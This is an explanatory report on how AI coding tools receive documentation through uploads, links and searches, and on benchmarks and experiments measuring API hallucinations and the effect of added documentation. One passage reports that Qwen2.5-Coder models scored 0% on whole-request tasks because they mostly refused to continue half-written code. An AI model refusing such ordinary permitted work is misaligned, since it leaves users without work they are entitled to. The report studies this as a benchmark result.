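| Accounting | 175,000 | 18,333 | 35,170 | 53,503 (31%) |

If the Tarnpay manual had been uploaded alone, the model would have received all of it. With the other two files, the model can reach a fifth of the manual only through search. If that fifth contains the list of functions renamed in version 4, the extra files have made the answer worse. OpenAI advises uploading fewer, more focused documents.

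Search may still find the missing passage. The model writes a search phrase, and ChatGPT looks for passages with the same words or a similar meaning. A model that remembers version 3 might search for "Tarnpay charge", which doesn't include the function name `create_payment`, so ChatGPT would have to find the passage on that function by its meaning. OpenAI says its GPT models search once per prompt and its o-series reasoning models usually search two or three times. The search could therefore find only some of the passages needed to answer a question about payments, refunds and error codes.

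These details may be out of date. OpenAI warns that they can change without notice, and the Enterprise guide describes a 128,000-token window and the o-series, both of which predate GPT-6. The general guide covers GPT-6.2 but doesn't specify how much of a file enters the context directly. The 110,000-token allowance may therefore not apply to other plans or to the newest models.

Claude Code works with files on the programmer's computer, so they don't need to be uploaded. Its reading tool returns the original text with line numbers, up to 25,000 tokens at a time by default. If a file is longer, Anthropic says, Claude receives the first part with a notice that it is a "PARTIAL view" and instructions for reading more. The tool does not read a text file larger than 256 KB in one go unless Claude requests a large read, an option Anthropic added in version 2.1.296.

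Claude can see from the notice that there is more to the file, but it may not read the rest. Claude Code also stops Claude from overwriting a file that Claude has only partly read, but Anthropic doesn't describe a similar check before Claude answers a question about such a file.

### Scans, pictures and spreadsheets

A scanned manual is a set of page images, so a program that extracts only digital text will find none, even though a person can read the pages.

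How ChatGPT reads a PDF depends on where the user puts it. If the user attaches the PDF to a chat, ChatGPT can interpret its images as well as its text. For files saved in a project or in a custom version of ChatGPT, OpenAI warns that embedded images may not be included automatically. A scanned manual, whose pages are images, could therefore work in a chat but supply almost nothing as a project file, even though its name would appear in both places.

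According to the Enterprise guide, ChatGPT ignores images in documents other than PDFs. If a Word file showed its code examples as screenshots, ChatGPT would read the surrounding text but miss all the examples. OpenAI suggests converting the file to PDF first.

For spreadsheets, ChatGPT usually writes a Python program to work on the file instead of placing the text in the context. That suits a table of numbers, but OpenAI gives the example of translating a ten-row file, which the model would do better by reading the words directly. A spreadsheet of a software library's error messages could have the same problem, and saving it as a text document would avoid it.

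Claude Code reads PDFs of more than 10 pages in ranges of up to 20 pages, using a separate program to turn the pages into images. This should allow a model to read scans, but it fails with an error if the user hasn't installed the program. Claude Code's reading tool also returns an error for some formats, including Excel files and ZIP archives. According to Anthropic, when a user mentions one of these files in a message, Claude receives the file's path but not its contents. As with a bare link, the model has a name but no text until it finds another way to open the file, such as writing a script, which is suggested in the error message.

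None of these companies publishes how often extraction fails on real manuals.

### Which differences could disappear

Links have some disadvantages that better product design can't remove. The tool may not have the user's login or be on the same private network as the page. The page may also change after the programmer reads it but before the tool downloads it. A programmer who saves the page as a file avoids both problems, but the file won't include later changes. If someone saved Tarnpay's manual last year, a live link would now be the better source.

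Product makers can change whether they cache, shorten or summarise linked pages. The Claude API already lets developers bypass the cache. According to Anthropic, it also processes a linked PDF in the same way as an attached one, so if the download succeeds, both should put the same material in the context. Claude Code, however, summarises most web pages but reads local files verbatim, so users can avoid the summary by saving the documentation in the project folder.

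A library's maintainers can also improve the result by serving their documentation as Markdown. Claude Code's fetch tool requests Markdown in preference to HTML, and a site that supplies it can remove most of the menus before a product receives the page.

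## Benchmarks of API knowledge without documentation

When a link fails, or a tool drops the few lines the model needs, the model has to write the API call from what it learned in training. Researchers measure how well models do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with known answers. They give the model each task without documentation and check the call it writes. A single model's results vary widely between APIs.

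### Four kinds of error

An API hallucination is code that calls a function that doesn't exist, passes a parameter that doesn't exist, or misuses a real one. Three of the examples below are mistakes by CodeGemma-7B, a small Google model, reported in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024).

A model may invent a function. One task asked for the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment" on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. CodeGemma wrote this call, shortened here:

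```
client.get_latest_upgrade_details(deployment_name=...)
```

The name repeats words from the request, but the real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

A model may also choose the right function and get its parameters wrong:

```
client.complete_lifecycle_action(LifecycleHookToken=...)
```

This function, from Amazon's cloud service, has parameters named `LifecycleHookName` and `LifecycleActionToken`, but no `LifecycleHookToken`. Leaving out Tarnpay's `request_id` would be the same kind of error.

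Sometimes the function exists but does a different job:

```
client.get_application_health(...)
```

The task needed `get_deployed_application_health`. A call to the wrong function can be hard to notice, because the program may run without an error and return the wrong information.

Finally, the call may belong to another version of the library. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked GPT-4o mini to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a Python library:

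```
sns.violinplot(x="x", y="y", data=data, bw=1.5)
```

Older code sets the smoothing with `bw`, but version 0.13.0 expects `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

How a benchmark labels an error depends on which versions of the library its makers cover. The old call `charge` counts as an invented function if they list only the functions in Tarnpay 4, but as a version error if they also list those in version 3.

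### CloudAPIBench

Jain and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) built CloudAPIBench from 622 short Python tasks, each requiring one function from the AWS or Azure libraries. The model receives a few lines of code that load the library and set up a connection, followed by a comment describing an action, such as "Add a user to an IAM group". The model must then write the call, in this case to `add_user_to_group`. The team wrote new tasks, with help from Claude 3 Sonnet, so that models could not have memorised the answers from existing programs.

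The team also estimated how often each function appears in public code. They selected the files that seemed to concern AWS or Azure from The Stack v2, one of the largest open collections of code for training models, and counted every definition or call of a function with a matching name. They classed an API as low-frequency if it appeared at most 10 times, medium-frequency if it appeared 11 to 100 times, and high-frequency if it appeared more than 100 times.

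To check an answer, the team used a stub, which is an empty function with the same name and parameters as the real one. A stub for Tarnpay's new function would look like this:

```
def create_payment(*, amount, currency, request_id):
    pass
```

Python raises an error if a call to this stub omits `request_id` or adds an unlisted parameter. A call is valid if Python accepts it. The valid call rate is the share of tasks for which a model writes a valid call.

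A call can pass the stub and still be wrong, because the stub doesn't check the values. For example, `amount=25` would pass, but it would charge the customer 25 cents instead of 25 euros. The stub also doesn't check the code around the call. In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong, 2024), 62% of the code that GPT-4 wrote for questions about 18 Java APIs misused them in ways that could cause problems such as crashes or resource leaks.

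Jain and colleagues tested 12 models. The table gives valid call rates for four of them, with their scores on HumanEval, a set of general programming exercises.

| Model | HumanEval | High-frequency APIs | Medium-frequency APIs | Low-frequency APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 31.44% | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 44.15% | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 52.45% | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
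| GPT-4o | 90.20% | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |

GPT-4o's percentages correspond to 192 of 205 high-frequency tasks and 103 of 267 low-frequency ones. Even the smallest StarCoder2 model did well on common functions, so the task format was not the main obstacle.

Better general programming skill improved performance on rare functions only slightly, since a model can program well without knowing what Microsoft named a function. GPT-4o beat DeepSeekCoder-33B by almost 38 points on HumanEval but by less than 4 points on low-frequency APIs.

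Of GPT-4o's failures on low-frequency APIs, 53% were calls to invented functions, 34% were incorrect uses of the right function, and 13% were calls to the wrong real function. Invented functions also made up more than half the failures of the other four models with a reported breakdown.

### Frequency and cause

These results are consistent with models learning an API by seeing many examples of it, but they show only a correlation. Rare functions may also be newer, belong to more specialised services or have less predictable names. Jain and colleagues reduced another possible difference by choosing functions with a similar range of required parameters in each frequency group.

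The counts are also approximate, as the team acknowledges. A rare function can look common if it shares its name with a common function from another service. The Stack v2 is StarCoder2's training data, but only a stand-in for GPT-4o's, which the team could not examine.

Some correct answers may be guesses. The comment for the low-frequency function `get_network_resources` begins "Get details of network resources", so a model could construct the name without having seen it. GPT-4o's 38.58% therefore probably overstates how many of the rare functions it had memorised.

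A stronger test of cause would vary how often an API appears in the training data while keeping the API the same. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports a related experiment on small models and cyclopts, a Python library newer than their training data. For each of 67 functions and other named items, the researchers trained the models on three listings of its parameters. The models memorised the listings, but when asked for a parameter by its position, a model with 4 billion weights named the right one only 2.7% of the time. The models were small and the question was unusual, but the result suggests that the kind of training example matters as well as the number.

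### Requests to web services

With a web API, a program sends a request over the internet to a company's server. The request needs a web address and a method, such as GET to read something or POST to create it. Together these form an endpoint, which works roughly like a function name. Parameters can go in several parts of the request.

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) introduced WAPIIBench, a set of 395 tasks that covers every endpoint in the published specifications of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the tasks from the specifications, and the team checked all of them by hand and corrected 58.

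One task asks for a new calendar with a given name. A correct answer in JavaScript looks like this, with the address shortened:

```
axios.post(".../calendars", { summary: "Team events", timeZone: "Europe/Berlin" });
```

In Google's calendar API, the parameter for a calendar's name is `summary`. A model that has not memorised this would reasonably guess `name`, and the request would be wrong.

The team ran each answer in an environment that intercepts the request before it leaves the computer. They compared the request's method, address and parameters, including parameter values, with the expected ones, so the test is stricter than CloudAPIBench's stub. The model wrote the whole request in one version of the test, and received the correct endpoint and filled in the parameters in the other.

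| Model | Whole request | Parameters only |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 70B, the best open model | 30% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 77% |

None of the 21 open models, whose weights anyone can download, solved more than 40% of the tasks, and the best reached 40% only when given the correct endpoint. When the models wrote the whole request, 14% to 39% of the URLs in the code that ran were not in the specification. When they were given the correct endpoint, 6% to 31% of the parameters they wrote were not valid for that endpoint. They also left out required parameters and chose real endpoints that were wrong for the task.

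Some low scores had little to do with API knowledge. The Qwen2.5-Coder models scored 0% on whole requests because they mostly refused to continue a half-written line of code. When given the endpoint, the 14-billion-parameter version solved 37% of the tasks.

In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), the same team reran the benchmark with a slightly different prompt and updated software. That Qwen model now solved 47% of the parameter tasks, above the earlier maximum of 40% for open models. GPT-4o fell from 77% to 59% on the same tasks. The team describes the differences from its earlier results as small, but an 18-point drop makes close comparisons between models unreliable.

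Maninger and colleagues also created 28 tasks from real programs on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The open models that produced working code wrote the request correctly in 47% of these tasks on average, compared with 13% of the original tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to real programs mostly using popular endpoints, which also appear often in training data. But the GitHub tasks also included surrounding code that may have helped, and some models may have trained on the same files.

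### Code for another version

A model trained on thousands of examples of a library can still write code for the wrong version. An early benchmark of this problem, VersiCode, covered 300 libraries and 2,207 versions. According to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), GPT-4o scored more than 50 points lower on VersiCode than on standard programming benchmarks. *GitChameleon* (2024) added tests that run the code, with 116 problems about real changes to Python libraries.

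GitChameleon 2.0 has 328 problems from 26 libraries. Each problem names a version, and Misra and colleagues run the answer with that version installed. They chose versions released between 2014 and 2023, which most of the tested models should have seen in training. Without documentation, the best models still solved only about half the problems: 51.2% for OpenAI's o1, 50.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 48.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

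Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. GPT-4o's score rose by about one point, while o1's fell by ten. Showing the model the error from a failed test helped much more, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 65.9%. The error message gives the model new information about the installed version, much as a short piece of documentation would.

Scores also depend on how the benchmark treats deprecated functions, which still work but which the library's makers advise against using and may later remove, breaking code that relies on them. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) reports that, on tasks that involve updating old code, the best of its specially adapted models scored 80.49% when deprecated functions counted as correct and 50.00% when they did not.

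### How far newer models have closed the gap

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent results. It tested 13 models on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three popular Python libraries for machine learning and scientific computing. The models had to fill in missing calls in real programs, name functions from descriptions, and list functions' parameters from memory. The paper compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version examined, with evolving ones, which were added, changed or removed.

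| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |

The gap roughly halved between GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and GPT-5.5, which it released a year later. The models in the table answered without extended reasoning. When Cipollone and colleagues turned it on for three models, scores rose, but the gap still widened from older releases to newer ones.

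Newer models also invent fewer parameters. When GPT-4.1 listed the parameters of PyTorch functions whose parameters had changed, 27.0% of its answers had never appeared in any recorded version, and 11.5% belonged to a different version. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.5% and 6.3%, so invented parameters are now about as common as parameters from the wrong version for PyTorch. For SciPy, invented parameters are still more common.

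PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy are among the most widely used Python libraries, so these scores are probably higher than a typical library's would be. In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved an average of 55.3% of tasks across three versions of Qiskit, a library for programming quantum computers. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but the result shows that a high score on popular libraries doesn't carry over to every specialised one.

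Models still accept requests for software that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with such requests, much as Jung and Gonen did with invented terms. The models went along with 33% of the requests involving nonexistent Java APIs and 94% of those involving nonexistent packages in npm, the main public collection of JavaScript libraries. For the five largest models, the rates were 15% and 87%.

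None of these benchmarks gives results for the latest models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists release dates of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5, September for GPT-6 Sol and October for Gemini 4 Argon, and LibEvoBench includes none of the three. These models may have narrowed the gap further.

### New, private and mismatched versions

When an API is newer than a model's training data, the model can only guess at it from naming habits and older versions. For models whose training data ended partway through the releases in LibEvoBench, scores on evolving functions fell by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

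A later training date helps but doesn't solve the problem. The training data of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended after every release in the benchmark, yet these models had the largest gap on the newest releases. Cipollone and colleagues suggest that programmers had not yet written much code for those releases. They did not measure this directly, but scores on stable functions in the same releases held steady, so age alone cannot explain the drop. If they are right, a model trained a month after Tarnpay 4 came out could still default to `charge`, because years of older examples would outnumber the new ones.

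Private APIs are even harder for models. A company's internal library does not normally appear in public code, so waiting for a newer model won't help. Private libraries are also hard to study, because outsiders can't repeat a test on code they can't see. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) substitutes two public libraries first released in 2024, on the grounds that they are largely absent from training data. Such substitutes become less realistic as newer models train on them.

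Version mismatches affect even old and popular libraries, because many programmers do not use the latest version. Cipollone and colleagues examined about 70,000 GitHub files that list the libraries a project needs, and found many projects using versions several years old. A model trained on code for all these versions has to work out which version each call belongs to.

Stating the library version in the prompt barely helps. On evolving PyTorch functions, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With extended reasoning, the gains were 1.7 to 2.8 points.

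Cipollone and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the version, and the model never used it. They argue that models look for documentation only when they detect a gap in their knowledge, and that they don't detect one when they remember a familiar call from another version.

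## Controlled experiments that add documentation to the prompt

Benchmarks without documentation measure what a model can do from memory. To find out what documentation adds, researchers give the same model the same tasks with documentation in the context and change nothing else. They insert the text themselves, so a passage is missing or wrong only when they have chosen to test that case.

### Which part of an entry helps

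Jain and colleagues ran such an experiment on CloudAPIBench, their set of cloud-service tasks, with the small open model StarCoder2-3B. They gave the model the documentation entry for the function each task needed, followed by the unfinished code, and varied how much of the entry they included.

| Text added | Average tokens | Valid call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
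| Name and short description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of parameters | 53 | 86.82% |
| Name, description and list of parameters | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full entry | 685 | 88.75% |

Including the function's name raised the rate by 11 points, and adding a description raised it by only another half a point. Adding the list of parameters to the name raised the rate by 34 points. Parameter names are partly arbitrary, so describing `create_payment` as "takes a payment from a customer" would not show that `request_id` exists or is required, but a list of the three required parameters would.

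The scoring also favours parameter lists. CloudAPIBench ignores parameter values, so a model scores no higher for using the full entry to learn that Tarnpay takes amounts in cents. Full entries' 2-point advantage over parameter lists therefore probably understates their value in real programs. Jain and colleagues also cut full entries off at 5,000 characters, which may have removed useful details from the longest ones.

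Full entries used 13 times as many tokens as parameter lists. The difference hardly matters for one function in a million-token window, but for a library with 1,000 functions, full entries of this length would take up 685,000 tokens and parameter lists 53,000.

### When the wrong entry arrives

A real product has to find the documentation entry that a question needs. Jain and colleagues simulated this step. The model wrote a first attempt at the call, a program used that attempt to search the documentation, and the model tried again with the result in its context. The researchers controlled how often the search returned the right entry, which they call its precision.

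At 50% precision, with one entry per task, StarCoder2-3B's valid call rate rose from 11.61% to 46.07% on low-frequency APIs but fell from 84.39% to 67.32% on high-frequency APIs. The model could already call most high-frequency APIs correctly without documentation, and the wrong entries caused errors. Precision had to exceed 80% for the model to do as well on these APIs as it had without documentation. Supplying two or more entries instead of one recovered part of the loss.

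GPT-4o lost even more. The last column of this table gives its results with a method that retrieves documentation only for some tasks.

| API frequency | No documentation | Always retrieving | Retrieving when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93.66% | 54.63% | 94.15% |
| Medium | 78.67% | 53.33% | 82.00% |
| Low | 38.58% | 47.94% | 55.43% |
| All tasks | 66.40% | 51.45% | 74.60% |

GPT-4o did worse overall with documentation from a search that was wrong half the time than with no documentation. Jain and colleagues attribute the drop to the model's sensitivity to irrelevant text. Their prompt also told the model to use the retrieved documentation as a reference, and GPT-4o may have followed that instruction too literally.

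Irrelevant documentation can even make answers worse on tasks that involve no special library. In *To See is Not to Master*, a search added passages about numba-cuda, a library for programming graphics processors, to ordinary programming exercises. The HumanEval score of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights fell from 85.43% to 58.96%. When one exercise asked for a check of whether a dictionary's keys were all lower case or all upper case, a small Llama model given the numba-cuda text wrote code to do this on a graphics processor. Larger and newer models may be less affected by such text, but the result is a reason to remove old attachments before asking about something else.

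### Retrieving only when needed

Jain and colleagues tried two ways of deciding when to retrieve. The first checks whether the function in the model's first attempt exists, and retrieves documentation only if it doesn't. This restored StarCoder2-3B's rate on common functions to 85.37%, but its rate on rare ones was 35.96%, about 10 points lower than with constant retrieval. The check misses calls to a real but wrong function, and calls to the right function with the wrong parameters.

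The second method measures confidence as the lowest probability the model assigned to any token in the function's name. The researchers then combined the two methods in five large models, retrieving documentation if the function did not exist or if confidence was below 0.8. GPT-4o triggered retrieval on 3.41% of the high-frequency tasks and 50.56% of the low-frequency ones. It also did better on low-frequency APIs than with constant retrieval, probably because retrieving a wrong entry would have spoiled some answers that were already correct.

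For Tarnpay, a check against a list of version 4's functions would catch the old call, because `charge` no longer exists. But if version 4 had kept the name `charge` and only added `request_id`, the check would find the name and the model would write it with high confidence, so neither method would retrieve the documentation. The same weakness would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool in Cipollone and colleagues' tests. A programmer who knows that the library has changed can avoid this problem by supplying the documentation instead of relying on the model to search for it.

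### What reliable delivery is worth

A short calculation shows when the choice between a link and an upload should matter most:

accuracy = r·g + (1 − r)·m

Here r is the chance that the right passage reaches the model, g is the model's accuracy with the passage, and m is its accuracy from memory. StarCoder2-3B's results give g = 0.8875 with the full entry, m = 0.1161 for a rare API and m = 0.8439 for a common one. Assume that r is 0.95 for an upload and 0.5 for a link. These two values are only illustrations, since the real ones depend on the product and the page. For a rare API and an upload:

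0.95 × 0.8875 + 0.05 × 0.1161 ≈ 0.85

| | Upload (r = 0.95) | Link (r = 0.5) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare API | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| Common API | 89% | 87% | 2 points |

The difference equals g − m multiplied by the gap between the two values of r. It is large when the model knows little about the API, and it is zero if the link delivers the passage as reliably as the upload.

The value of g is an average over all the APIs in the benchmark, so it is probably somewhat too high for rare ones and too low for common ones. The formula also assumes that a model without the right passage answers as accurately as it would from memory alone. Jain and colleagues' experiment at 50% precision allows a rough check. They measured 46% for rare APIs, close to the formula's 50%, and 67% for common APIs, where the formula gives 87%.

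The gap arises because the model received a wrong entry whenever it did not receive the right one. Entries in that experiment contained a description and a list of parameters, and the model averaged 87% when it had the right one. For the overall rate on common APIs to fall to 67%, the model must have written valid calls only about half the time with a wrong entry, compared with 84% with no entry. If a link fails to open, the model has to rely on its memory, which may be good enough for a common API, but a link that returns a page about a similar function can make the answer less accurate than no page would.

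### Libraries the model barely knows

*Readme_AI* (2025) reports a small test in which Llama 4 Maverick was given a link to the code for Hedgehog, a library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and asked for a one-sentence description. The model wrongly described Hedgehog as a platform for testing numerical methods. After a tool added the library's documentation to the context, the model correctly described it as a library for running computations in parallel on mixed hardware. The test covered only one question and one model, but the added documentation was the only difference between the two attempts.

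Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, ran a much larger test. They chose four Python libraries that each appear in fewer than 100,000 files on GitHub, compared with more than 5 million for the data library Pandas. For each of 1,017 functions, they took an example program, removed the call to the function and asked the model to restore it. The model received the preceding code and the expected output, along with either no documentation, five entries chosen by a search, or only the right entry. The table gives the average success rates of four models on Ibis, one of the less common libraries, and on Pandas.

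| Library | No documentation | Five retrieved entries | The right entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19% | 57% | 74% |
| Pandas | 56% | 80% | 91% |

As in the calculation, documentation helped most where the models' memory was weakest. But even on Pandas tasks, retrieved entries raised accuracy by 24 points, whereas they lowered it for common APIs in CloudAPIBench. The search in this experiment was better and usually placed the right entry among the five retrieved. For one of the Qwen models, adding documentation turned a correct answer into a wrong one on only about 4% of tasks.

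These success rates are close to a best case, because the entry for each function contained the example the team had used to create the task. The model could copy the missing call from its context. A programmer's own task rarely appears word for word in a manual.

### Examples and parameter lists

Chen and colleagues then removed the code examples from the entries, and the larger Qwen model's success rate across the four libraries fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. Much of the drop occurred because the search seldom found the right entry without the examples. When the researchers always supplied the right entry, removing the examples lowered the rate from 79–90% to 56–84%.

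Removing the separate list of parameters made little difference, which seems to contradict the results on CloudAPIBench. But the descriptions that Chen and colleagues kept included each function's signature, the line that gives its name and parameters, so the model still had the information that helped StarCoder2-3B most.

The value of an example also depends on how closely it fits the task. For 133 functions of the Ivy library, the team could supply a different example from the one behind the task, and all four models did slightly or considerably better without it. One of the smaller models rose from 66% to 78% when the team removed it. The models tended to copy details that did not apply. In one task the correct setting was `'SAME'`, but the example used `'VALID'` and the larger Qwen model copied it. After the team added four more examples, two with each setting, the model chose correctly.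 A fifth model, trained to reason before answering, solved only two more tasks with the mismatched example than without it.

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated the parts of the documentation more cleanly. They collected 1,670 tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had failed three times without documentation. The tasks involved functions that 20 Python libraries had added or changed since late 2023. They then supplied different kinds of information about the right function.

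| Information supplied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how the function works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| Everything | 71.4% |

The researchers had used the same examples when writing the tasks, which could have inflated the scores. When they repeated the test with fresh examples, all the scores fell but the main pattern remained.

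Documentation that listed only names and parameters led to valid calls 87% of the time in CloudAPIBench, but to correct solutions for only 43% of Liu and colleagues' tasks. CloudAPIBench checks only the form of a single call, whereas Liu and colleagues run the completed program and usually check the values passed to the function or the result it returned. A list of parameters is often enough to write a well-formed call, but an example also shows how to prepare the inputs and use the output.

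For functions whose parameters had changed, though, adding the name and parameters to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4%. It made almost no difference for entirely new functions. An example shows one working call, but not which parameters are required or what has changed since the last version. A programmer who uploads only part of Tarnpay's manual should therefore include both the tutorial on payments and the reference entry for `create_payment`.

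### Valid calls and working programs

Programs that combine several unfamiliar functions are harder for models to write. *To See is Not to Master* reports tests in which models received exact specifications of every function they needed from one of two recent libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, solved 37.87% of the ndonnx tasks with the specifications and 27.22% without them. On numba-cuda, it solved 39.04% with them and 29.95% without.

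Across three smaller models, adding the specifications reduced the share of ndonnx calls that named a nonexistent function from 26.27% to 1.58%. However, the models used fewer than half of the functions that each task required. In one task, the specification of `multiply` stated that at least one input must be an ndonnx array, and the entry just before it described the function that makes one. Although both entries were in the prompt, the model passed its input to `multiply` without converting it, and the program stopped with an error. *Learning from Execution* (2026) found a similar result on private-library tasks, where every model stayed below 60% even with perfect retrieval.

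Training can improve a model's use of documentation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B further on some functions and tested it on others. With documentation for the new functions, its score rose from 71.3% to 82.8% or 85.3%, depending on the training method. Without documentation, it still solved at most 2.3% of the tasks. Many of the models in these tests date from 2024, and later ones have probably had more training of this kind.

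### Whole documents or selected passages

A product must put either all of a large manual or only selected passages in the context. Selecting passages can lower accuracy even when the search finds the right function. When Liu and colleagues replaced the complete information with the five best matches from a search, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell from 71.4% to 51.0%. On the 960 tasks where the search found the right function in all four conditions they compared, the score was still 6.4 points lower than with the complete information. Either part of the information was missing, or the other matches distracted the model. In an example of distraction from Chen and colleagues, a search for the Polars function `starts_with` also returned `ends_with`, and the model chose the wrong one, although it solved the task when it had only the right entry.

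Search also works less well when the question is in ordinary language. A question like "How do I take a payment?" gives a search less to match than pasted code does. In a further test on Polars, Chen and colleagues replaced the half-finished code with a written request, and the search placed the right entry among its five results only 31% of the time. Average success still doubled, from 21% to 43%.

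Splitting a page into passages can separate facts that belong together. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) compared searches over whole web pages with searches over pieces of them. One search model's ranking score was 15.8 out of 100 with pieces and 44.2 with whole pages. Part of the improvement must come from having fewer items to search, and the score measures how well a search finds relevant text, not how well a model answers from it.

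Retrieval is especially hard for questions that depend on two separate facts. According to *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), a search through a million tokens needed to return 96 items to cover every question that depended on one fact, and 890 to cover every question that depended on two. Many systems return five or ten. A question about taking payments with Tarnpay would depend on two facts if the manual introduced `create_payment` on one page and explained on another that `request_id` is required.

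Supplying all the documentation avoids the problem if it fits in the model's context window. The full documentation of GRASS GIS, a mapping program, is about 12.2 million characters long, according to *ScienceCUA* (2026). At four characters per token, that is about 3 million tokens, three times what a million-token context window holds. ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, has 1.7 million characters of documentation, or about 425,000 tokens. *ScienceCUA* therefore supplied selected pages for some programs and the full text for others, such as the proof checker Lean 4.

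### Losses in long contexts

Text can make answers worse even when it fits in the model's context window. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the facts and the question in short problems. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

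Filling the gap with blank spaces also lowered accuracy, so distracting content was not the whole cause. The larger models in the study usually lost less accuracy. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval was unchanged with 15,000 tokens of spaces and fell by 3.1 points with 30,000. Gemini's fell by 11.0 points with 7,500 tokens but only 1.8 with 30,000, so the losses did not grow steadily with length. All these models are now old, and the sizes of their losses are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

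Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copied out the relevant facts, then received a new, short prompt containing those facts and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on a long-context test by up to 4%. A programmer could do the same by asking for the manual's entry on `create_payment`, then pasting that entry into a new conversation with the question.

More recent experiments also find that extra text can help little or do harm. In *MemoryDocDataSet* (2026), increasing the context from 4,096 to 60,000 tokens raised a model's overall score only from 0.317 to 0.323 out of 1, and slightly lowered its score on questions about documents alone. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that accuracy first rose and then fell as a system added more passages. The first additions made the needed facts more likely to be present, while later ones mostly added distracting text.

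The strongest recent evidence for selective reading comes from Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on seven sets of questions about long inputs. In one condition, the model received the whole input in its context. In the other, the input was stored in files, and the model used simple commands to search them and read parts as often as it needed. Compared with giving the model the whole input, selective reading changed Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40.0 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9. The researchers estimate that selective reading cost at most a quarter as much.

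Shorter contexts may not be the only cause of the largest gains. Some inputs ran to 500,000 tokens or more, well beyond Opus 4.5's context window of 200,000. The commands also let a model search for exact words or count them, which a model reading the whole input could not do. Apart from some questions about code, the tests did not involve software.

With this kind of selective reading, a model that finds a reference to another page can open that page, which it cannot do with a single search that returns five passages. This approach suits a manual the size of ChimeraX's. Tarnpay's manual is 25,000 tokens long, within the 16,000 to 50,000 tokens that Belcak and colleagues count as a short context, so their results give little reason to split it.

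## Coding-agent trials that compare ways of supplying documentation

A coding agent usually has to decide whether to open the documentation, which may be on the programmer's computer or on a website. Several companies and research groups have given agents the same tasks while changing how the agents could access documentation or written guidance. In some trials the change nearly doubled the share of tasks completed, and in others it made no measurable difference.

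### Vercel's trial of new functions

Vercel develops Next.js, a framework for building websites. Version 16 introduced functions such as `connection()` and `forbidden()`, which were missing from the training data of the models then in use. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes a January 2026 trial in which an agent wrote code that needed these functions.

Two of the four set-ups included a skill, which is a folder of instructions and reference material. The agent first receives only the skill's name and a short description, and opens the rest if it seems relevant. Another set-up used AGENTS.md, a text file in the project's main folder that the agent receives in every session.

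| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A skill containing the documentation | 53% |
| The skill, and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent opened the skill in 44% of cases without the instruction and in more than 95% of cases with it.

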